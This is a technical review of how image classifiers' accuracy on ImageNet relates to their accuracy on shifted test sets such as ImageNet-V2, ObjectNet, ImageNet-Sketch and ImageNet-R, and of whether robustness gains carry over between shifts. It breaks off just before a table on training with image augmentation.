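# Whether accuracy on one distribution shift predicts accuracy on another across independently trained image classifiers

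## The four test sets and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "teapot". For more than a decade researchers have trained and compared these networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs. The usual score is ImageNet accuracy, the share of the original ImageNet validation images (photographs kept out of training) that a network labels correctly. A distribution shift is a difference between the kind of images a classifier was trained on and the kind it is tested on, for example in style, in setting or in how someone chose them. Several groups have built test sets to measure how much a shift lowers accuracy, and accuracy on one of these sets is a shifted accuracy.

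Suppose that network A labels more sketches correctly than network B. If we should expect A to do better on ObjectNet too, a set of photographs of household objects at odd angles in people's homes, then a single shifted test set could stand in for many, and an engineer who picks a network by its sketch score has probably picked well for the photographs. If not, the sketch score predicts little beyond performance on sketches. Whether we should expect A to do better on both depends a good deal on how A and B were produced.

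### What the test sets contain

| Set | Images | Classes shared with ImageNet | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 1,000 | photographs from Flickr |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | new photographs from Flickr, chosen by the same procedure |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 113 of its 313 | photographs that workers took at home, in random poses |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | black-and-white sketches from Google Images |
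| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | paintings, cartoons, toys, embroidery and other renditions |

The full ImageNet has 21,841 classes, but nearly all of these results use a subset of 1,000 classes with about 1.2 million training images. ImageNet's makers searched the photo-sharing site Flickr in the late 2000s, using several queries for each class, and then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online market for small tasks, to pick out the images that showed the object. Most papers both develop and test their models on the validation set, so it serves as the standard test set here.

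Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made ImageNet-V2 by repeating this process. They collected Flickr images from a similar upload period, matched the documented mix of queries within each class, and gave MTurk workers the original instructions and task format. They then sampled 10,000 images from the approved candidates. Although the new set was meant to have the same content, the networks they tested lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, with the best one falling from 83% to 72%. Sampling error cannot explain this drop, because with 10,000 images the 95% confidence interval is at most about one point either way.

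Two explanations remain. Years of tuning against the same validation images may have inflated the old scores, or the new images may be slightly harder. Recht and colleagues favour the second, partly because the newer networks, which had more opportunity to benefit from such tuning, lost less accuracy than the older ones. They could also recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images in their candidate pool. A later analysis by Engstrom and colleagues attributed much of the drop to statistical bias in how the new set was built, and estimated that only 3.6 points remain after correction. ImageNet-V2 is the mildest of the four shifts, and the size of the shift depends on small choices in data cleaning. The set exists in several versions that differ in those choices, so two papers that report "ImageNet-V2 accuracy" may have used different images.

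ObjectNet also consists of photographs, but its scenes were assigned at random. People put photographs on Flickr because they want to share them, so chairs mostly stand upright in rooms where chairs belong, and a network can exploit such regularities. To reduce them, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, randomly chose the room (one of four), the viewpoint (one of three) and the object's rotation (one of 50). MTurk workers received the name of an object on their phones, in nearly all cases without an example picture, and checked whether they had one at home. The phone then showed an animated box with labelled faces, turned into the required position, and laid that box over the camera view while the worker posed the object. The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 images. Barbu and colleagues threw out about 48% of them, many because workers had photographed a screen instead of an object.

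Six well-known networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on the ImageNet images of the same classes. Barbu and colleagues traced much of the loss to background, rotation and viewpoint, which they had randomised. Accuracy varied by about 15 points between the most and least favourable backgrounds, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. When they kept only the favourable settings, accuracy mostly returned to ImageNet levels. People did far better than the networks on ObjectNet, scoring around 95% in a preliminary measurement with seven annotators.

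ObjectNet contains only indoor objects that a worker can safely move, so it has none of the dog breeds and other animals that fill much of ImageNet. Some objects are hard to turn, so pose and class remain somewhat linked. A network trained on ImageNet can be tested only on the 113 classes that the two datasets share. At an average of about 160 images per class, that leaves about 18,000 of ObjectNet's 50,000 photographs.

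The other two sets test classifiers on images other than ordinary photographs. ImageNet's annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", so training on ImageNet alone exposes a network to few such pictures. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built ImageNet-Sketch to test whether networks rely too much on local patterns such as colour and texture. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, restricted the results to black and white, took the first 100 for each class and deleted the wrong ones by hand. They wanted 50 images per class, to match the ImageNet validation set, and made up any shortfall with flipped and rotated copies, so some images are near-duplicates. AlexNet, which reaches about 56% on ImageNet, labelled 12% of the sketches correctly.

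ImageNet-R, where R stands for renditions, covers a much wider range of styles. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected images mainly from Flickr, using queries that paired a class with a term such as "cartoon", "origami", "tattoo", "plush object" or "video game". MTurk workers filtered the results, and graduate students then checked them by hand. They limited the dataset to 200 classes because renditions of some objects, such as radiators, are harder to find than renditions of others, such as strawberries. With all 1,000 classes, the annotators would also have had to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier.

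ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the ImageNet classes, which changes the scoring. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), for instance, restricts a network's predictions to those 200 classes on both ImageNet-R and the matching ImageNet images, a subset called ImageNet-200. Hendrycks and colleagues report that ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, classifies 92.1% of ImageNet-200 and 36.1% of ImageNet-R correctly. The same architecture scores about 76% on the full validation set, so comparing 76% with 36% would understate the drop in accuracy by 16 points.

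ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch overlap. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) describes ImageNet-Sketch as semantically a subset of ImageNet-R, since sketches are one kind of rendition. The two sets also share images, because Hendrycks and colleagues copied the line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch into ImageNet-R, leaving out mirrored duplicates, all-black images and one faulty class. With 50 sketches for each of 200 classes, up to about 10,000 of the 30,000 images in ImageNet-R could come from ImageNet-Sketch. If a network that does well on one set also does well on the other, the shared images may be part of the reason.

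Published versions of ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, score about 78% on ImageNet, 67% on ImageNet-V2, 41% on ImageNet-R and 29% on ObjectNet. These figures come from different groups and use different class lists, so they don't strictly rank the shifts by difficulty.

### Effective and relative robustness

A network can have high accuracy under a distribution shift because it handles that shift unusually well, or just because it is a better classifier overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under the shift, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate under the shift, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5, and most people would call the first more robust.

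Their remedy is to ask how far a network's shifted accuracy exceeds what its standard accuracy would lead one to expect. Write acc₁(f) for the accuracy of network f on the standard test images and acc₂(f) for its accuracy on the shifted ones. Effective robustness is then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where β is the baseline trend, a fitted line that turns a standard accuracy into the shifted accuracy of an ordinary network. For each shifted test set Taori and colleagues fit a separate β. They use only what they call standard models, 78 of them, trained on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet data with no step aimed at robustness. A network on the line has ρ = 0. Where the shifted set covers fewer classes, they compute acc₁ on the ImageNet images of those same classes, for the reason that the ResNet-50 figures above make plain.

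Effective robustness can mislead if taken alone. Some change to the training could lower both accuracies and still leave the network above the line, because the line falls as well. So Taori and colleagues add relative robustness, which compares a network f′ that includes the change with the network f from which it derives:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

A useful change should make both ρ and τ positive, because ρ can be positive while τ is negative. Among ResNet-50 networks with adversarial training (training on images that an attacker has subtly altered to cause errors), for example, Taori and colleagues found an average ρ of +4.3 points and an average τ of −8.5 points on a set of video frames. On average, these networks were above the trend but less accurate on the frames than the plain ResNet-50.

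The fit uses the logit scale, which converts an accuracy p to log(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39, 90% becomes 2.20 and 95% becomes 2.94. A step from 50% to 55% is 0.20 and a step from 90% to 95% is 0.75, which seems right because the second step removes half of the remaining errors. Taori and colleagues chose the scale because it gave the best straight-line fits in their data, but it need not do so for every shift. On ImageNet-A, which contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, the trend bends sharply at that network's accuracy, so they had to fit the line in two pieces.

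Here is an example with invented round numbers. Suppose that the baseline trend for some set of sketches divides the odds of a correct answer by six. On the logit scale this is a straight line of slope 1, lowered by log 6, or about 1.79. In percentages it means that an ordinary network with 60% on ImageNet gets 20% of the sketches, one with 80% gets 40%, and one with 90% gets 60%. Now take four networks:

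| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches | Baseline prediction | ρ | τ, against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, an ordinary network | 80% | 40% | 40% | 0 | |
| A, a larger ordinary network | 90% | 60% | 60% | 0 | |
| C, B retrained with heavy distortions | 60% | 35% | 20% | +15 | −5 |
| D, B retrained with mild distortions | 80% | 46% | 40% | +6 | +6 |

A beats B by 20 points on sketches, and neither has any effective robustness. If ordinary networks also follow a rising trend on ObjectNet, A should win there too, but we could predict that from its ImageNet accuracy without the sketch results. C has the largest effective robustness of the four but is a worse choice than B for either kind of picture. ImageNet accuracy does not predict D's six-point lead over B, and the definitions don't determine whether that lead would reappear on ObjectNet.

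Because ρ is a distance from a fitted line, it depends on which networks are included in the fit. Other definitions of effective robustness use different baselines.

### Correlation and the choice of networks

The usual measure of whether two accuracies move together is the correlation r, which equals their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. When each network is plotted as a point, an r of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 means that there is no linear relation, and −1 means that they lie exactly on a falling line. R² is the share of the variation in one accuracy that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for, and with a single predictor it is the square of r. Squaring makes a weak relation easier to recognize, since an r of 0.9 gives an R² of 0.81 but an r of 0.3 gives only 0.09. Neither number measures how much accuracy the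 networks lose under a shift. If every network lost exactly 11 points on a new test set, r would still be 1.

R² also depends on how widely the networks differ in accuracy. In another invented example, shifted accuracy follows ImageNet accuracy along a line, with a scatter around it of one point in standard deviation. If the shifted accuracies predicted by the line have a standard deviation of 10 points across the networks, R² is 100/101, or 0.99. If the networks are so alike that this standard deviation is only half a point, R² is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, even though the line and the scatter are the same.

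We can therefore test whether accuracy on A predicts accuracy on B in two different populations. The first is a model collection, a set of different published models tested on the same images. For example, the 204 models of Taori and colleagues range from AlexNet to networks trained on a billion Instagram images, with ImageNet accuracies from 32% to 88%. Nearly everything varies between the models, including the architecture, the amount of data and the year. When accuracies on sketches and on ObjectNet rise together in such a collection, an obvious common cause is that some models are better classifiers in general, which is why Taori and colleagues treat standard accuracy as a confounder.

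The other population consists of repeated runs of one recipe. A recipe is everything that fixes a training procedure (the data, the architecture, the settings) except the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. The seed typically determines the starting weights, the order of the training images, and the random crops and flips applied to them. Each run uses a different seed, so the networks differ only by chance, and their ImageNet accuracies are close together. This leaves little of the common cause that dominates a model collection. If the runs that did well on sketches also did well on ObjectNet, that would be evidence that a network can pick up some general robustness by chance in training.

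Across published models, accuracies on the shifted test sets rise together, largely because all of them follow ImageNet accuracy. Across 1,000 runs of one training recipe, they are nearly unrelated, except for those on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which share images. Someone choosing between two published networks can therefore have some confidence that the one that does better on one shift will do better on another. A team that trains the same network with ten seeds and keeps the one with the best sketch score has little reason to expect it to handle odd photographs better too.

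## Surveys of many different models: accuracy across shifts

Several groups have tested large collections of models on ImageNet and on shifted test sets and plotted one accuracy against the other. The studies that established the pattern date from 2019 to 2021. The first was by Recht and colleagues, who tested a decade's worth of classifiers on ImageNet-V2. The oldest used Fisher vectors, among the best methods before convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s. The models' ImageNet accuracies range from 21% to 83%.

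All of them lost accuracy on the new images, but few changed places by more than a step or two. Some of the models, with their ranks among all those tested:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Rank | ImageNet-V2 accuracy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 1 | 72.2% | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 4 | 72.2% | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 21 | 67.0% | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 23 | 66.1% | 24 |
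| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 30 | 65.3% | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 43 | 61.9% | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 64 | 44.0% | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 65 | 24.1% | 65 |

The swap at the top means little, since the two networks tie at 72.2% and each figure is uncertain by almost a point. Recht and colleagues estimated that accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is about 1.11 times ImageNet accuracy, minus 20.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 1.19 for the slope. Because the slope is above 1, the more accurate networks lost fewer points, which they took as a sign that robustness had improved along with accuracy.

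Whether the better network loses less depends on the scale. AlexNet's odds of a correct answer fall from 1.30 to 0.79, a factor of 1.65, while PNASNet's fall by a larger factor, 1.87, from 4.85 to 2.60. The straight line on the percentage scale also fits poorly at the bottom of the range, where it predicts 18.8% for Fisher vectors instead of 24.1%. A straight line on the logit scale through the points for AlexNet and PNASNet misses Fisher vectors by two percentage points and passes within about half a point of every other model in the table.

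### More models and more shifts

ImageNet-V2 copies ImageNet closely, so a preserved ranking there may not seem surprising. Taori and colleagues also tested harder shifts. Across their 78 standard models, R² with ImageNet accuracy was 1.00 for ImageNet-V2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of single video frames. They attribute the 0.83 to categories that match ImageNet's poorly, and perhaps to the set's small size (2,530 images). Size can hardly be the main reason, because the video set with the better fit has only 1,109 images.

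More surprisingly, ImageNet accuracy accounts for nearly all the variation in ObjectNet accuracy between networks, even though they lose far more accuracy on ObjectNet than on ImageNet-V2.

In an appendix, Taori and colleagues plot the same collection of networks on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. They describe the two plots as similar and as following the broad pattern of the other shifts, in which shifted accuracy rises with ImageNet accuracy and the networks furthest above the trend had extra training data. The similarity between the plots is not strong evidence of anything, because the two datasets share images. Paintings and sketches also may not have been new to the networks with extra data, since some had trained on a billion Instagram images and Taori and colleagues did not know how many of those were renditions.

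ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, does not follow the linear trend. Models less accurate than that ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. The linear trend holds only for test sets that were not filtered against one particular network.

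All of these models classify ImageNet's own categories, and nearly all of them are neural networks. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) investigated how far the pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models and made about 100,000 evaluations, many of them on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane, where training takes little compute. Each time, they trained many models on images from one source, tested each model on held-out images from that source and on a shifted set, and plotted the two accuracies against each other.

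Their axes use the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. Like the logit scale, it stretches the ends of the range, and the two give nearly identical fits. Both fit slightly better than plain percentages. On ImageNet-V2, R² is 0.98 with plain percentages and rounds to 1.0 on either stretched scale.

| Training images | Shifted test images | R² | Models |
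|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a repeat of its collection | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite photographs, 2002–2013 | the worst-scoring world region, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |

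The variety of the models matters more than their number. The CIFAR-10 collection contains some twenty families of neural network, as well as nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests, support vector machines and logistic regression, which all work directly on the pixels. Within single families, Miller and colleagues changed the depth of the network, the learning rate and the strength of regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple). They also cut the training set from 50,000 images to as few as 1,000, and tested a network after each of its 350 passes through the data. Each of these changes moved models along the line relating ordinary to shifted accuracy, with an R² of 0.99 in every case on a second repeat of CIFAR-10. So a large network trained briefly and a small one trained to the end will have about the same shifted accuracy if they have the same ordinary accuracy.

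### Where the lines fail

In Miller and colleagues' study, the clearest case where accuracy on one distribution failed to predict accuracy on another was Camelyon17, a medical dataset in which a classifier decides whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The training patches come from three hospitals and the shifted test patches from another, which stains and scans its slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one, and the R² between the two accuracies was 0.40.

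Averaging each model's results over ten training runs left R² at 0.39, so randomness in training does not by itself explain the weak correlation. Varying the colours of the training patches to imitate the differences between hospitals raised R² to 0.77, and also averaging over ten runs raised it to 0.95. However, all the models trained with colour variation had fairly high accuracy on the hospitals seen in training, so it is unknown whether less accurate models would follow the same line.

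The scatter may come partly from the test images. The 85,054 patches from the new hospital come from only ten slides, so many of them look alike, and a network that does badly on one slide will misclassify thousands of patches. Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and cats, making test sets of 10,000 images by repeatedly distorting a small number of originals. The points scattered widely with one or two originals per class but fell close to a line again with a hundred or more, as R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94. Building the training set the same way had much less effect.

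Artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images gave mixed results. Fog and brightness changes produced good lines, but random noise added independently to each pixel gave an R² of only 0.44. Noise with the same statistical structure as the images gave 0.93. This difference matters for theories of why the lines exist. Many of the same corruptions gave straighter lines on ImageNet, and Miller and colleagues left the reason open. Photographs from wildlife cameras produced two lines. Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed one, with an R² of 0.88, and those trained only on the wildlife photographs followed the other, with an R² of 0.54.

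Miller and colleagues added classical methods, including random forests and nearest neighbours, to the ImageNet collection. These models have very low accuracy, far below that of the standard networks that determine the baseline trend, but they still lie fairly near the trend on three of the four main test sets (ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R). The trend predicts their accuracy less well on ObjectNet, so a line that holds for neural networks on that test set may not hold for other kinds of model.

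It is also easy to deliberately build a model that falls off the line. Network B from the invented example in the previous section scores 80% on ImageNet and 40% on sketches. If a coin flip determines whether each image gets B's answer or a random label, the mixture scores about 40% on ImageNet and 20% on sketches. The invented trend predicts 10% on sketches for a network with 40% on ImageNet, so the mixture is about 10 points above the trend even though it is less accurate than B on both sets. Miller and colleagues raise this kind of case. The trends hold among the models that people actually train, but not for every possible classifier.

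### How much the other tests add

If accuracy on every shifted dataset follows ImageNet accuracy, running many robustness tests may add little information beyond it. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Djolonga, Yung and colleagues tested this by comparing 39 models on 23 robustness measures, including accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, video frames and artificially corrupted ImageNet images. All the measures were highly rank-correlated, meaning they put the models in nearly the same order.

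Djolonga and colleagues then tried to measure how much information each test adds beyond ImageNet accuracy. The 39 models fall into 12 groups by how they were trained. For instance, some were trained only on ImageNet, while others were first trained on much larger image collections. The researchers fitted a simple statistical classifier to predict a model's group from its ImageNet accuracy alone, then added up to two other measures. Most measures hardly improved the predictions. The most helpful ones use new photographs or video, while those based on distorted copies of ImageNet pictures added very little.

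Each group has only about three models, and Djolonga and colleagues warn that a different selection might give different results. Guessing a model's group is also an indirect way to measure information, since two groups could differ in robustness by amounts that matter in use and still be hard to tell apart. But a second analysis supports the same conclusion. They retrained the models on 19 new tasks with 1,000 labelled images each and compared average performance on those tasks with average robustness. The correlation was 0.73, no higher than the correlation with ImageNet accuracy. When they subtracted ImageNet accuracy from the robustness score, the correlation fell to 0.12.

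### Adversarially trained networks

The collections from 2019 to 2021 consist mostly of networks with ordinary training. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a similar survey of 706 adversarially trained networks, taking 187 from earlier publications and training the rest. They tested the networks on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, on four natural variants of CIFAR-10, and on 15 corruptions at five strengths each. For every shift they recorded ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack, which is the share of images that a network still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them.

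Both scores correlate closely with their unshifted counterparts, with an R² above 0.9 for most shifts. R² is lower for ImageNet-A, for renditions of CIFAR-10 classes, and for noise, fog and contrast. On most CIFAR-10 corruptions, the adversarially trained networks fit a line much more closely than the ordinary networks tested by Miller and colleagues. The linear relationship therefore also holds under adversarial training, though the lines may differ from those for ordinary networks.

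Some individual models are exceptions. One published CIFAR-10 network ranks 22nd in the collection for accuracy under attack on ordinary images but 57th for overall score under shifts. The main reason is that its performance falls sharply on noisy images, which nothing in its results before the noise tests indicated.

### From two trends to a third

Most of these surveys plot each shifted accuracy against accuracy on ordinary images, and seldom one shifted accuracy against another. A trend between two shifts follows by algebra. Let x be ImageNet accuracy on the logit scale, and let a and b be the accuracies on two shifted sets, say sketches and ObjectNet, on the same scale. If both follow straight lines,

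a = m₁x + c₁

b = m₂x + c₂

then the first equation gives x = (a − c₁)/m₁, and putting that into the second gives

b = (m₂/m₁)·a + c₂ − (m₂/m₁)·c₁

This is again a straight line, with slope m₂/m₁. It holds even if sketches and household objects have nothing in common, as long as accuracy on each set follows ImageNet accuracy.

The algebra works on any scale, provided that both lines share the same horizontal axis. Li and colleagues print two such lines for CIFAR-10 networks, in plain percentages. With x for accuracy under attack on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the average over the natural shifts is 0.64x − 6.30 and the average over the corruptions is 0.79x − 4.16. Their R² values are 0.99 and 0.98. Eliminating x gives

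natural = 0.81 × corruption − 2.93

| Ordinary images | Corruptions | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 27.4% | 19.3% |
| 60% | 43.2% | 32.1% |

If a network's accuracy on corrupted images is 43.2%, one can predict from that alone that its accuracy on the natural shifts will be 32.1%, without testing it on ordinary images.

The strongest network in the CIFAR-10 ranking of Li and colleagues scores 70.8% on ordinary images under attack. From that score, the two lines predict 39.0% and 51.7%, an average of 45.4%, and the measured average is 44.5%. A much weaker network, which scores 43.3%, has a predicted average of 25.8% and a measured average of 25.4%. For the network that collapses on noise, the predicted average is 38.4% and the measured average is 35.1%.

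If the lines were exact, the network with the highest ImageNet accuracy would also be the most accurate on every shifted test set, as Miller and colleagues conclude for shifts where the trend holds. The shifted sets would then be useless for ranking models. In practice, models scatter around each line, and only through this scatter can accuracy on one shifted set help predict accuracy on another beyond what ImageNet accuracy already predicts.

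### Models with the same ImageNet accuracy

A correlation across a whole collection is a poor tool for studying the scatter. Write rₐ for the correlation of one shifted accuracy with ImageNet accuracy and r_b for that of the other, and let s be the correlation between the two scatters, that is, between how far models lie above or below the one line and how far they lie above or below the other. By the standard formula for partial correlation, the correlation between the two shifted accuracies is

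r = rₐ·r_b + s·√((1 − rₐ²)(1 − r_b²))

In the results of Taori and colleagues, the trends for ObjectNet and for the better-fitting video set each have an R² of 0.95. If we treat the ImageNet accuracies on the matching classes as one quantity, the formula for the correlation between ObjectNet and video accuracy becomes r = 0.95 + 0.05s, where s is the correlation between the models' deviations from the two trend lines. The value of r is 0.95 if the deviations are unrelated, 1.00 if every model that beats the ObjectNet line also beats the video line by the corresponding amount, and 0.90 if every such model falls equally short on video. Most readers would call all three correlations very high, even though they imply completely different answers to whether robustness to one shift carries over to the other.

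The wide range of accuracies in the collection causes this. AlexNet and ResNet-152 are 22 points apart on ImageNet and 23 points apart on ImageNet-V2. Pairs like that one dominate the calculation, so deviations of a point or less barely affect it. Miller and colleagues conjecture that models with ordinary training lie within one percentage point of the line on shifts like ImageNet-V2. That margin is small for a collection that spans tens of points, but too large to reliably rank networks that differ by less than a point.

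When Li and colleagues dropped the weaker models from their fits, R² fell more for the shifts where it was already low. They conclude that the models that break the trend are mostly the more accurate ones. However, a narrower range of accuracies also lowers R² by itself, so the drop doesn't show which explanation is right.

Four plain ResNet-50 networks in the collection of Taori and colleagues, all classed as standard models, have ImageNet accuracies between 75.7% and 76.1%. Their distances from the ImageNet-V2 trend are −0.8, −0.6, −0.4 and +0.3 points. The network at +0.3 has the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the four, but because the trend rises by only about 1.1 points for each point on ImageNet, it has the highest accuracy on ImageNet-V2, by somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6 points. Gaps this small could come from the particular 10,000 images in the test set, from lasting differences between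 the networks or from both, and an R² of 1.00 across 78 models is compatible with any of these.

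## Surveys of many different models: gains beyond ImageNet accuracy

After accounting for ImageNet accuracy, do models with high effective robustness ρ on one shifted test set also have high ρ on others?

Failing to control for ImageNet accuracy can make two forms of robustness look closely linked when they aren't. Gu and colleagues reported a correlation of nearly 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy on images with altered brightness, hue or saturation. They measured video robustness as accuracy on the frames around one that the network had already labelled correctly. Taori and colleagues argue that networks that are more accurate in general still score higher on this measure, and also do better on altered colours. When they correlated effective robustness instead, they got values between about 0.1 and 0.5. Some of the difference may come from the data, since Taori and colleagues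 used video sets that human experts had cleaned more thoroughly.

One ResNet-50 in the collection, trained on images with altered saturation, lost only 1 point of accuracy when the test images had altered saturation, while an ordinary network lost 12. The training barely helped on video, where this model lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19.

### Corruptions, attacks and natural shifts

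Artificial shifts are easy to produce because researchers can alter images that already have labels. Taori and colleagues tested whether robustness to such alterations predicts robustness to natural shifts. They used 38 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, and four adversarial attacks, and averaged each group. They then calculated ρ for the more than one hundred models outside the 78 standard ones. Most of these models had robustness training or extra training data. The table gives the correlation between the models' ρ on the artificial and natural shifts.

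| Natural test set | Image corruptions | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Video frames (ImageNet-Vid-Robust) | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Video frames (YTBB-Robust) | 0.52 | 0.36 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that extra robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6% of the variation in extra robustness on ImageNet-V2, and it accounts for none on ObjectNet. With a hundred or so independent models, chance would produce correlations of up to about 0.2 in either direction. Many of these models are variants of the same few networks, which allows larger chance correlations, so the values for ImageNet-V2 are hard to distinguish from zero.

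The strongest correlation is between two similar shifts, adversarial attacks and small changes between neighbouring video frames, both of which people can hardly see. Taori and colleagues also scored the video sets more strictly, counting a frame as wrong if the network mislabelled it or any of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. Effective robustness on this test correlates with robustness to attacks at 0.84 for one video set and 0.70 for the other. Its correlation with robustness to reduced contrast and to fog is around −0.6. Adversarially trained networks do well on neighbouring frames but handle low contrast worse than ordinary networks, so a gain on one shift can come with a loss on another.

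Some single corruptions predict natural shifts better than the average does, but the correlations can depend on how the altered images are produced. Effective robustness to changed brightness correlates with ImageNet-V2 at 0.56 and with ObjectNet at 0.48 when the images come from the published files. Altering the images in memory just before testing lowers the correlations to 0.34 and 0.11. The published files have gone through an extra round of JPEG compression, which may account for much of the difference. The ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes also showed no gain, lying 0.28 points below the ImageNet-V2 line.

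The low figures for ImageNet-V2 may partly reflect noise. Most networks with robustness training lie within one point of its baseline trend, and the test's margin of error is also about one point. Some of this error cancels because all the networks are tested on the same images, but the rest can hide a weak relation.

Noise can't explain the weak overall correlation of 0.35 between extra robustness to corruptions and extra robustness on ImageNet-R, where some gains exceed 20 points. Among networks with robustness training other than adversarial training, the correlation is 0.76. These networks mostly trained on distorted images, and the ones that gained on artificial distortions also gained on paintings and cartoons. The adversarially trained networks and those with extra data follow other patterns, which weakens the correlation across all the models. So whether robustness to corruptions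 predicts robustness to renditions depends on how the networks were trained.

### Accuracy drops in place of effective robustness

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about artificial tests. They trained networks of one architecture, adding a different one of 40 corruptions to each network's training images. Two corruptions "overlap" if training on either one also helps with the other. They grouped the corruptions by their patterns of overlap into six categories. Five roughly match how the corruptions look to a person (spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions), and the sixth is a mixture.

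They then tested 21 published networks on all 40 corruptions and measured how many points of accuracy each network lost. The losses had an average correlation of 0.67 for two corruptions from the same category and 0.10 for two from different categories. A network that loses little accuracy on one blur will probably lose little on another, but its loss on blurs predicts very little about its loss on colour changes.

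To compare corruptions with natural shifts, Laugros and colleagues built thousands of small benchmarks by picking corruptions at random from a chosen number of categories. They correlated the 21 networks' average losses on each benchmark with their losses on five natural test sets. The table gives the mean correlations for four of these test sets.

| Natural test set | 6 corruptions from 2 categories | 6 corruptions from 6 categories | 18 corruptions from 6 categories |
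|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| ObjectNet | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Covering more categories helps even when the number of corruptions stays the same, which suggests that natural shifts change several properties of an image at once. But the correlations are far higher than those of Taori and colleagues, probably mainly because Laugros and colleagues use the plain loss of accuracy, which depends on ordinary accuracy. Losses on two test sets can therefore correlate even if effective robustness on the two is unrelated.

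Laugros and colleagues recognize that comparing accuracy losses requires networks with similar ordinary accuracy, and say that their networks meet this condition, but the collection seems too varied for that. It includes an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a large ResNeXt-101 (a wider relative of the ResNets) pretrained on Instagram images. Similar networks score 62.4% and 84.2% on ImageNet in the tables of Taori and colleagues. According to the line that Recht and colleagues fitted, a network with the lower score should lose about 13.3 points on ImageNet-V2, and one with the higher score about 10.9. This difference of 2.4 points is larger than nearly all the effective robustness measured on ImageNet-V2.

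Ordinary accuracy can't explain all of these correlations, or losses on corruptions from different categories would also correlate strongly. Its influence should be greatest on ImageNet-V2, where ρ is small, and least on ImageNet-R, where ρ varies widely. This fits the results for two existing corruption benchmarks that Laugros and colleagues tested for comparison, which correlate with losses on ImageNet-V2 at 0.86 and 0.92 but with losses on ImageNet-R at only 0.57 and 0.44.

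### Gains on two natural test sets

Taori and colleagues don't report how effective robustness on one natural test set correlates with effective robustness on another, but their results for individual networks allow a rough comparison. The table lists networks trained on distorted images that gained a good deal on one natural test set. The first two were trained with both AugMix, which applies random mixtures of simple image operations, and DeepAugment, which passes each image through a second network with randomly altered weights.

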